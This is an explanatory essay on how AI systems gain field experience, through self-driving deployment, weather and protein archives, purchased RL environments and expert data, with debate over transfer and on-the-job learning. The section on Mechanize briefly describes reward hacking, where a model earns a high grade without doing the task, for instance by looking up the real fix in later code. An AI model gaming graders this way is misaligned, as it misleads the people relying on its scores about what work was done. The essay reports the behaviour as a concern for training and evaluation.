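Real use exposed the fault, but it could have done so outside Austin. The same release ran across the fleet, and schools in Atlanta recorded six violations. Austin's violations were probably easier to find because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. More practice on Austin's streets before the launch would not have helped, since a later update introduced the fault. The incident is strong evidence that a driving system needs monitoring in service after every major change, but it does little to show that the system must learn each city separately.

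### How much local driving remains

Self-driving systems now need less local experience than they did, but they still need some. Waymo still starts in a new city with people driving its cars manually, and it retrains its system when a local test reveals a weakness. Even Wayve's account, the most favourable to transfer, includes 500 hours of American driving. That figure covers a whole country, however, and a model that has adapted to one American city may need very little additional experience for the next.

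Checking that a self-driving system is ready for a new city may now take much more driving than teaching it what it still has to learn there. A company can't know in advance which cities will require retraining, so it has to test in all of them. Millions of miles in dry Phoenix, for example, give a company little chance to discover that its cars mishandle flooded roads. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

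## Archived outcomes in weather forecasting and protein structure

Waymo learns how its cars treat a stopped school bus only when a car encounters one, on the road or in simulation. Developers of weather models have an easier job because weather services have recorded the atmosphere for decades, whether or not anyone had a new model to test. A developer can pick a day in 2019, have the model forecast the next ten days, and look up what happened.

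Weather models and protein models are probably the clearest cases of AI that became useful in a field without practising there first. They learned mainly from archives in their own fields, so broad pretraining does not explain their success. That success supports the claim that experience can come from somewhere other than deployment, but it is not evidence that knowledge from general text carries over.

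### How a weather model learns from the past

The best-known AI weather models learned from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid) by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) explains that the Centre blends the observations from each 12-hour period with a short forecast from a physics-based model. The forecast helps fill in places without measurements.

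Training and testing then go roughly like this:

1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, $x_t$, which includes temperature, wind and humidity at many heights.
2. It predicts the state one step later, usually six or twelve hours.
3. The training program compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error.
4. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the next input:

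$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+2} = f(\hat{x}_{t+1}), \qquad \dots$$

5. Developers score the forecasts against years that they kept out of training.

Google DeepMind trained an early model of this kind, GraphCast, on weather data from 1979 to 2017. That period contains about 57,000 six-hour steps, each with a recorded result. According to *GraphCast* (2022), the model produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate conventional single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 measures.

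GraphCast's training penalized the square of each error, which encourages timid forecasts. Suppose a storm will either hit a town with winds of 100 knots or miss it and leave winds of 20 knots, with equal probability. A single forecast of 60 knots has the lowest expected squared error, although it will be wrong either way. Newer models produce many possible forecasts, and developers can train them on a score for the whole set, the continuous ranked probability score:

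$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is the observed value, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives 100 and 20 knots equal chances scores 20 whichever occurs, while one that puts all its probability on 60 knots scores 40.

### Two hurricane seasons

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* in August, describes a cyclone model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and expert-curated records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate on average as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this gain with about a decade of ordinary progress.

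The model then had to forecast storms that hadn't happened yet. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* dates the model's introduction to June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center began using it in official forecasts that season. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that by the end of the season it was already among the best models for both path and strength. Meszaros notes that new models usually take years to refine after their introduction, but this one seems to have needed very little refinement.

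It did well again in 2026. Up to September 6, its track forecasts beat the center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). In October, it correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but the model also did well on average over two seasons.

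Live experience still helps in forecasting a storm's intensity. DeepMind's model only matched the official intensity forecasts in 2026, and the best guidance came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases as it goes. Part of HCCA's advantage may come from combining models, so the result doesn't show how much the running corrections help. The European Centre's AI model predicted intensity less accurately than simple historical averages. In August, its developers added a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. They had to know about the fault before they could fix it, but the data they needed were already in the archive.

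Lowry also describes a weakness that accuracy scores don't measure. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were the most accurate, but at first they jumped around from one run to the next. Human forecasters prefer to adjust gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because officials have to plan evacuations around the forecast. ERA5 records past winds but not how a county reacts when the forecast changes every six hours.

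### Laboratory work as stored experience

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A laboratory that wants to find the shape by experiment typically has to produce the protein, purify it, crystallize it and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays, which can take months or years. Researchers deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971.

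Each entry in the archive pairs a protein sequence with its shape, so it gives a model both a problem and its answer. Laboratories have already done the trial and error that produced the answer, and the model doesn't have to repeat it, so it makes sense to call the archive stored field experience. But the archive is selective, because laboratories mostly deposit what worked. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues note that drug companies hold many more structures privately, along with records of molecules that failed to bind. They propose pooling such data for training.

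Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 learned from the Data Bank and also drew on the sequences of billions of proteins whose shapes nobody had measured. These sequences contain indirect evidence about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a matching one in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close to each other. Škrinjar and colleagues credit this evidence for AlphaFold2's success on proteins with no close relative in the Data Bank. It did worse on "orphan" proteins, which also lack related sequences. The sequences are arguably a second store of experience, since organisms whose vital proteins misfolded tended not to survive.

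Scientists could trust AlphaFold2's results because it was tested in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Organizers give contestants the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Contestants submit predicted shapes, and assessors compare them with the experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold2 came close to laboratory accuracy on most single proteins. Contestants now also compete on harder problems, such as predicting how several molecules fit together. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a Chinese team took several first places at the seventeenth contest, in Rome. The team's system generates candidates with several prediction engines and then chooses among them.

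General-purpose models have recently started predicting protein shapes too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents on this and found that they did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) attributes the ability to memory and notes that recent models seem to have trained on large amounts of biological data. If so, the general-purpose models are using the same archives through pretraining.

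### When an archive is enough

Weather and protein structure have several things in common that make their archives unusually good teachers:

1. Somebody recorded the outcomes. ERA5 gives a result for every six-hour step, and an entry in the Data Bank is itself a result.
2. The archive matches each outcome to the information available beforehand. Epic's sepsis tool broke this rule by relying on antibiotic prescriptions.
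3. The same laws hold in the archive and in use. A warmer climate makes some conditions more common, but air still moves according to the same physics as in 1979.
4. The system's own actions don't affect the outcomes. A forecast can't push a hurricane off course, whereas a self-driving car that brakes late changes what the driver behind it does.
5. Fresh cases keep arriving for blind tests. Every summer brings new storms, and laboratories keep working out new structures.

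Unlike AlphaZero, a weather model can't learn by experimenting, but condition 4 means it doesn't need to, because observation is enough when the observer's actions would not affect the outcome.

Even so, an archive may not contain the kind of case that matters most. Researchers have measured how much this hurts in both fields.

### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest cyclones from the archive and trained an AI model called FourCastNet on what was left. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and made several versions of the model:

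- The full version trained on everything.
- The weak-storm version trained without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data.
- A control version lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms.
- Two regional versions lost the strong storms of only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

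The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

The full version and the control both predicted the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The weak-storm version's typical forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals, and none of its forecasts reached the lowest pressure that occurred. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The control had lost just as much data, so the missing storms must have caused the failure.

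The weak-storm version forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the full version, so a developer looking only at its average scores would have had no reason to worry. Its output also gave no sign that its intensity forecasts for the Category 5 storms were unreliable, so an official using them would have prepared for a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming.

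The regional versions did better. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that storms there would intensify, and it matched the full version on 3 of 13 storms. Experience in one ocean therefore partly replaced experience in another, a bit like Waymo's move from Phoenix to Dallas. The weak-storm version was also trained on plenty of equally low pressures outside the tropics, but those didn't help because the storms there work differently. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms further from the equator.

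In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than FourCastNet, including FGN, the design behind DeepMind's WeatherNext. FGN gave better track forecasts than the European Centre's physics-based system for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. Its advantage in the wider weather forecast was also larger around cyclones than for the world as a whole, whereas one would expect a smaller advantage there if it could handle only common conditions.

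FGN's strongest winds were still too weak, which may be partly because the ERA5 archive underestimates peak winds in cyclones. FGN was trained further on more accurate data, but its storms remained closer to ERA5's than to those in the newer data. This doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the problem, since Chalumeau and colleagues didn't train a version without it. DeepMind's separate cyclone model was also trained on direct records of each storm's strength, which probably helps explain why it predicts intensity better.

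These newer tests don't overturn the 2025 experiment, because the newer models' training data still included strong storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite an April 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and others in which physics-based models still beat AI on record-breaking weather. The equations in a physics-based model apply to storms of any strength, so the model depends less on past examples of similar storms.

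One possible remedy is to invent the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would make Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022, turn west like Hurricane Sandy. The resulting storm's pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar variants of four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. This could fill real gaps, but the invented storms are only as realistic as the weather model that generates them. A model that makes strong storms too weak would produce training data with the same fault.

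### Drug molecules in unfamiliar positions

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers want to know exactly where and how a molecule will attach. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the drug molecule's position together. The public archive has much less data on these pairings, because laboratories have usually observed a given drug-like molecule in only a few proteins.

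Škrinjar and colleagues built a test called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 structures released after September 2021, when the training data for the four models they compared ended. For each structure, they looked for the most similar training example, judged by the protein pocket and the molecule's position in it. They counted a prediction as correct if it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (about the width of two small atoms) of its true position and got most of its contacts with the protein right.

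All four models got worse as the targets became less familiar. In the least familiar group, with similarity scores of 0 to 20%, AlphaFold 3 was right 23.3% of the time, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International.

A conventional docking program, which fits a molecule into a pocket using approximate physics, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar targets when given the protein's true shape. This suggests that the unfamiliar targets are not simply harder. On familiar targets, placing each new molecule in the position of its closest match in the training data came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, at least when only the molecule's position was scored. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from recalling similar cases.

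More training data helped in a limited way. Boltz-2, a newer model, was trained on over 25,000 additional structures from almost two more years. More of the test targets resembled its training data as a result, but it performed no better on those that still did not. The extra data covered more targets without noticeably improving how well the model captured the underlying chemistry.

In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (October 2026), Kim, Correy and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 489 unpublished structures from a project to develop drugs against one coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 40% for docking, and it did about as well on molecules chemically unlike those in its training data.

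But the protein itself was familiar. Up to 326 of the team's earlier structures were public before the models' training ended, and many of the new molecules, though chemically new, bound the protein at the same few well-known points. The models did badly when the protein took an unusual shape. In 20 cases, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of them. Together, the two studies suggest that a co-folding model is useful in the middle of a drug project, when the laboratory has already mapped the target, but much less useful at the start.

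Users also need to know which predictions to believe. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examines seven models that each made 25 predictions per target. For about three quarters of targets, the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong. For the rest, picking the prediction with the highest confidence score succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

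Agreement among the 25 predictions was a better guide to which were correct than the model's own confidence. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction chosen at random, a measure of agreement ranks the correct one higher about 87% of the time, compared with about 76% for the model's confidence. Checking agreement is an easy way to spot some of the gaps in an archive, though the predictions sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

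A better method can also improve predictions. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, which predicted 50% of targets correctly in a group where AlphaFold 3 had predicted 23.3%. If IsoDDE learned from the same public structures, the improvement shows that earlier models failed to use much of the information in the archive, and Davidson's optimism about data efficiency looks more reasonable. If the company added private data, the gain may only mean that fewer targets were unfamiliar to the system.

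### Medical records and court files

Hospitals and courts have enormous archives too, but neither kind meets all five conditions.

| Condition | Medical records | Court files |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes recorded | Often missing after the patient leaves | Missing for most settlements |
| Inputs matched to outcomes | Partly; notes omit much of what the doctor saw | Partly; advice and drafts stay private |
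| Stable laws | Biology yes, treatments and record-keeping no | No; legislatures and courts change them |
| Unaffected by the system's actions | No | No |
| Fresh blind tests | Possible with new patients | Possible with pending cases |

The fourth condition causes the most trouble in medicine. Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients may develop sepsis, and 40 of them would have done so without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 30 of those cases. The record then shows sepsis in only 10 of the 100 patients, so the tool appears to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If developers retrain it on these records without allowing for the treatment, it will learn that real warning signs are harmless. Hospitals also can't replace randomized trials with a larger archive, partly because trials can show what would have happened to a patient on a different drug and records can't.

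Some medical tasks are much more like weather forecasting. Whether an X-ray taken last year showed a fracture doesn't depend on a model's output today, and later scans often reveal the answer. A model could learn to read such images from an archive, without any time in a clinic, if the archive contains enough of the rare and confusing ones.

The cases recorded in court files also aren't typical. Most lawsuits settle, often on confidential terms, and the ones that reach a judgment tend to be those both sides thought they could win. A model trained on judgments alone would learn a distorted picture of how ordinary disputes end. Opposing lawyers respond to each other's filings, so an argument that worked well in archived cases may stop working once every firm has a model that suggests it.

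Courts could still provide excellent blind tests. A developer could publish a model's predictions for every pending appeal in a court before the judges rule. This would be about as clean a test as CASP, but it wouldn't measure how well the model can influence decisions, which is most of a lawyer's job.

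## Expert data and practice environments bought by AI laboratories

AI companies can pay people to create records of how a job is done when no good ones exist. They hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tasks and judge the results, and they buy simulated workplaces where a model can practise those tasks by trial and error. The companies have already trained their models on much of what these professions publish, so the purchases suggest what they think is still missing.

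### How the practice is made

Firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake recruit the professionals. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) explains that these contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions, decide what earns credit and sometimes grade a model's attempts. Other firms build the software where the work takes place, such as a working copy of a shopping site or an office chat program. Mercor bought one of these builders, Deeptune, in July 2026. Mercor's experts write the tasks and rubrics, and Deeptune supplies the applications the tasks run in, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026).

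Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI. They describe a reinforcement-learning environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. For example, a task in a copy of Excel might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

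The model then attempts the same task many times. In a common method, the training program compares each attempt's grade, $r_i$, with the average grade for the group, $\bar{r}$:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and one attempt in 64 succeeds, the success is about 0.98 above the average and each failure is about 0.02 below it. If all 64 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Buyers therefore want tasks that the model already gets right at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴).

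A model thus has to succeed at a job occasionally before it can practise it this way. Pretraining presumably provides much of that initial ability, so it helps make practice possible even where it can't replace it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. That is a sensible use of computing power, but a 70% success rate is far from dependable, and the model would have to gain the remaining reliability from other tasks.

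Practice tasks are easiest to create for software, because programmers have left detailed public records of their work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards, and no other test broke. This left about 21,000 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, the usual range for commissioned tasks, they would have cost between $4 million and $43 million. Most professions have no archive that a program can turn into tasks like these, so people have to write them.

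### A week's work at Mechanize

Mechanize, a company of about 35 people, makes software engineering tasks. In a guide for job applicants, Mechanize lists some of the failures it looks for in leading models. In one, a model adds a feature to an application that supports several languages but writes the text directly into the page, where the translation system can't reach it. An engineer who wanted to build a task around this failure would go through roughly these steps:

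1. She designs a larger job in which the mistake is likely. The company prefers tasks with several sources of difficulty, and it advises newcomers to make their first idea ten times harder.
2. She writes the grader. Ordinary software tests can check whether the feature works, while a language model with a rubric checks things like where the text ended up.
3. She runs leading models on the task, reads what they did and corrects the grader. This takes the most time.
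4. She explains why the models fail, and colleagues review the task.

The whole process takes about a week. Step 3 matters because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. In one example, the grader checked for a parameter name that the model had no way to determine. In another, a model saved its finished work to its own copy of the project, but the grader checked only the original and scored the work zero.

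A faulty grader can also give grades that are too high. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high grade without doing the task, for instance by finding the real fix in a later version of the code. Training on such a task would teach the model to look for the answer instead of working it out.

An AI laboratory then buys the task and trains a model on it. Mechanize does no training itself, and its account includes no results for a model before and after training, so it is unclear how general the lesson is. The model might learn to handle text correctly in that one application, or in any application with translations. It might also learn to check the local conventions before changing anything, which would be useful in a law firm or a clinic too.

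Reed interprets Mechanize's account as evidence that AI is advancing by patching one failure at a time. That fairly describes how engineers make the tasks, but what a model learns from them could still apply beyond the failures that prompted them. Testing the model on other work would show whether it does.

### What the laboratories pay

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews around the start of 2026. The Chinese prices are from 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data industry, and the lawyer's rate is from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

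| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| One record of a user's actions, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) |
| One complete record of a work task, in China | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) |
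| An hour of a civil rights attorney's time | $400 |

Each *Legal Research Bench* question took about four hours, which at $400 an hour would cost $1,600, not counting software or recruiting. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory also spends about $2,400 on computing power for every task it trains on, so a badly written $200 task can waste much more than its purchase price.

No one publishes a total for the industry, but *Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate, from investors and insiders, of more than $10 billion for training data in 2025. The figures for single companies are firmer. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document described by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to its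 contractors. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Whether AI laboratories spend a lot on expert data and environments depends on the comparison. Barber and Denain point out that OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on research computing in 2026, far more than any laboratory is known to spend on environments. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* reaches the opposite conclusion in its title. Both can be right, because a research budget covers many experiments as well as the training of finished models.

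A purchase shows that a laboratory expects the data or practice environment to help, but the laboratory may be wrong. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate their returns, train models with and without a supplier's data, and drop suppliers whose data prove messy. Those comparisons would be excellent evidence of how much purchased data and environments help, but they are trade secrets.

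### Dwarkesh Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this market fits badly with the belief that human-like AI is close. His argument is a dilemma:

1. Laboratories are paying to build particular skills into models, such as navigating a browser or making a financial model in Excel.
2. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, they can pick up these skills themselves, and building them in is pointless.
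3. If models won't soon learn on the job, AI that can do most people's work is not near.

Patel is an investor in Mechanize, so in step 2 he argues against the long-term value of a product he has a stake in.

Step 2 is too strong as stated. Patel himself considers the reply that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Suppose an AI laboratory buys a $300,000 replica of an office program and 500 tasks at $1,000 each, and spends $2,400 on computing for each task. The total is $2 million. If teaching a model the program on the job would take $50 of somebody's time at each workplace, the laboratory's approach breaks even at 40,000 workplaces. Popular office software is used in far more workplaces than that, but Patel's example is a skill that only one laboratory needs, for reading its own microscope slides, so building it in would never recover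 the cost.

However, this calculation assumes that copies can't share what they learn. If one copy could learn the program at one company and pass the skill to all the others, learning on the job would cost $50 in total, far less than the $2 million. Patel expects advanced AI to share lessons in this way. The reply is therefore strongest for skills that copies would have to learn from confidential work, because customers may not let a developer pool what the copies learn from it.

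A better objection to step 2 is about timing. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that laboratories buy practice because it works now, while learning on the fly doesn't. An environment that earns back its cost within a year was worth buying even if something better arrives after three years. Laboratories can also reuse it for later models.

People who can learn on the job also train before they start. Pilots spend many hours in simulators and surgeons spend years as trainees, because learning entirely on real passengers and patients would be too dangerous. Patel is right that nobody rehearses every program they might use, but a model that learned as well as a person would still need somewhere safe to make its first mistakes in flying or surgery.

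Step 3 is harder to fault, partly because Patel counts AI as human-like when it can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks nearly every job involves skills specific to one company or even one day. No set of skills taught in advance could cover those. But today's purchases are better evidence about today's models than about those of 2028. A laboratory that thought learning on the job had an even chance of arriving within two years would still buy practice environments in the meantime. Laboratories also have a commercial reason to teach PowerPoint, since office workers pay for models that can make slides. Patel overlooks this when he argues that a laboratory whose real aim was an automated AI researcher would have no need to teach it.

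Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the premise that laboratories are teaching skills one by one. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared today's practice tasks to the text used to train early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices along a roughly straight line. Amodei expects practice tasks to broaden in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code to many other tasks, and expects more transfer as they do.

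If Amodei is right, the particular skills hardly matter. A model that has worked in a thousand unfamiliar programs may learn the next one faster, so bought practice would help it learn on the job instead of replacing that learning. Reed fairly complains that Amodei supported this in the interview only with the analogy. In principle, a laboratory could easily test the claim by giving several copies of a model the same total amount of practice, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 programs, and counting how many attempts each copy needs to master a new one. Variety helped in Physical Intelligence's similar experiment with robots and homes.

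### Whether practice in one field improves others

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* separates a model's score on tasks like those it trained on from its score on a test that people wrote independently and kept out of training. Only the independent test measures how well the model's training transfers to new tasks, and developers can easily inflate scores on the practised ones.

Several groups ran controlled experiments in 2025, mostly with open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones. The most useful for the question of pretraining is *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, by Cheng, Hao and colleagues. They trained models by reinforcement learning on six kinds of problem and tested how practice on each kind affected performance on the others. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved easily with practice in other fields,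 while performance on logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables improved substantially only with practice on the same kind of problem. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes much more mathematics, code and science than the other three. Practice in other fields seems to help a model use what it learned in pretraining, but does little where it learned little. This suggests that practice in well-documented fields will not make up for missing records in others.

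*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, by Huan, Li and colleagues, found that most of more than twenty models tuned for reasoning did not transfer their gains in mathematics to other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The copy that learned by trial and error improved in other fields too, while the copy that learned to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. Laboratories use environments for both kinds of training. Barber and Denain report that some buyers, especially those behind the leaders, use them to collect good solutions for a model to imitate. Gains from the same environment could therefore transfer well at one laboratory and badly at another.

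The clearest negative result comes from *Breaking Barriers*, by Hu, Zhu and colleagues. They compared existing models before and after reinforcement learning, and also trained their own models on single fields. In both cases, the models improved greatly on tasks similar to the training data, but the gains carried over inconsistently and could disappear in fields that required a different pattern of reasoning.

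These experiments don't refute Amodei, because a model that practises in one field is like GPT-1 in his analogy. He predicts transfer from broad practice, and no 2025 experiment approached the range of practice that a leading laboratory now buys. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which stayed good at hacking without the material on cyberattacks, is closer to what he has in mind, but hacking is closely related to coding. Repeating the test with all legal or medical practice removed, and then measuring legal or medical work, would give much better evidence about transfer to distant fields.

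Informed people still disagree about how well this training transfers to other tasks. An environment company's founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate Patel published in August 2026, the host said that expert data underlie most of today's progress. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, expected more transfer. He pointed out that current models are fairly good at all parts of research and don't seem helpless outside the tasks they practised.

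### Freelance projects as a measure of progress

The Remote Labor Index tests whether models can complete paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The freelancers took an average of about 29 hours per project. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

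The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 working at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress on work that resembles a job much more than an exam does, though the best agent still fails most projects.

The rise doesn't show what caused it. Between the two dates, developers changed at least four things:

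- They pretrained new models, which may have learned more about design software or become better at interpreting images.
- They bought practice, some of which may have closely resembled freelance projects.
- They gained another year of data from use. Companies with popular products can turn customers' sessions into training tasks, as Barber and Denain note of the coding company Cursor.
- They improved the tools around the models and let them work for longer.

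Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from post-training. Purchased practice contributed to that improvement, but so did more computing power and better methods. To measure how much each source contributed to results on the Remote Labor Index, a laboratory would have to retrain a model without the purchased environments, then without the data from customers, and run both versions on the same projects. Each retraining would be expensive, and competitors could learn from the result what to buy.

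### What the spending implies

The laboratories already had nearly all public text and still went on to spend billions on tasks and simulated workplaces, so general text was evidently not enough for what they wanted their models to do. Some purchases are for testing, but an employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that training requests outnumber benchmark requests by 10 or 20 to one.

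The market also shows that much practice can happen outside the workplace. A model can make thousands of mistakes in a copy of an accounting program without losing anyone's money. But when success means that a patient recovers or a client returns next year, a rubric can only record an expert's prediction.

The expert's opinion also comes from field experience. A lawyer who writes a rubric knows which omissions matter because she has seen them harm real clients, and a record of a user's actions is itself field experience. So the model avoids practising on the public partly because it learns from people who have already done so.

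Even the sellers don't think generally useful practice is enough. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced Mercor's $20 billion valuation, Foody (2026) wrote that models lack knowledge of how people do a task and how a particular company does it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since Mercor now sells companies tests built from their own workflows. But his largest customers are the AI laboratories, and telling everyone else that the laboratories' models are ready to use would have been better advertising.

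## Knowledge that exists only inside one organization

Mercor's founder says that models don't know how a particular company does a task. He could mean knowledge that staff have recorded only in private files, messages and notes of past decisions, for example. He could also mean unwritten knowledge that staff carry in their heads, or facts about the work that nobody knows yet because people discover them only by trying it.

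Dwarkesh Patel tells a story that can illustrate all three. At a dinner, a biologist said AI would struggle with part of her work, deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model could easily learn it. Patel sided with the biologist, because someone would have to build a training process around the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

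Her laboratory's staining instructions and old labelled slides would be private records, which a model could use once it had access. Probably nobody has written down how she tells a real macrophage from a lookalike. If the laboratory changes its stain next month, nobody will know how macrophages look with the new stain until the first slides are ready.

The AI researcher was right about any single task. If the biologist can label a dot in ten seconds, a thousand labels take her less than three hours. But Patel thinks a job involves a hundred such judgements a day, and that they change from day to day. Labelling a thousand examples for each of two hundred judgements would take her about 14 weeks full-time. If a model needed only 20 examples of each, it would take her 11 hours. So the disagreement is largely about data efficiency.

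### Code that passed its tests

The best measurements of what outsiders miss come from software. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes meant to fix 95 reported problems. The changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Reed cites. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

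The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of fixing problems that take a person 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, but only problems that take about 8 minutes if the maintainers had to approve the fix. Both estimates involve some extrapolation.

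The maintainers could give three main reasons for a rejection:

- The change did not fix the problem or had bugs of its own. It would be wrong in any project.
- It broke other code. This can happen because a newcomer doesn't know what depends on what, but careful reading or testing often reveals it.
- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Only the conventions are local.

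The news site The Decoder notes that many rejections were for functional errors, not style, so local standards explain only part of the gap. METR counted wordy code and breaches of convention together, so the size of that part is unknown.

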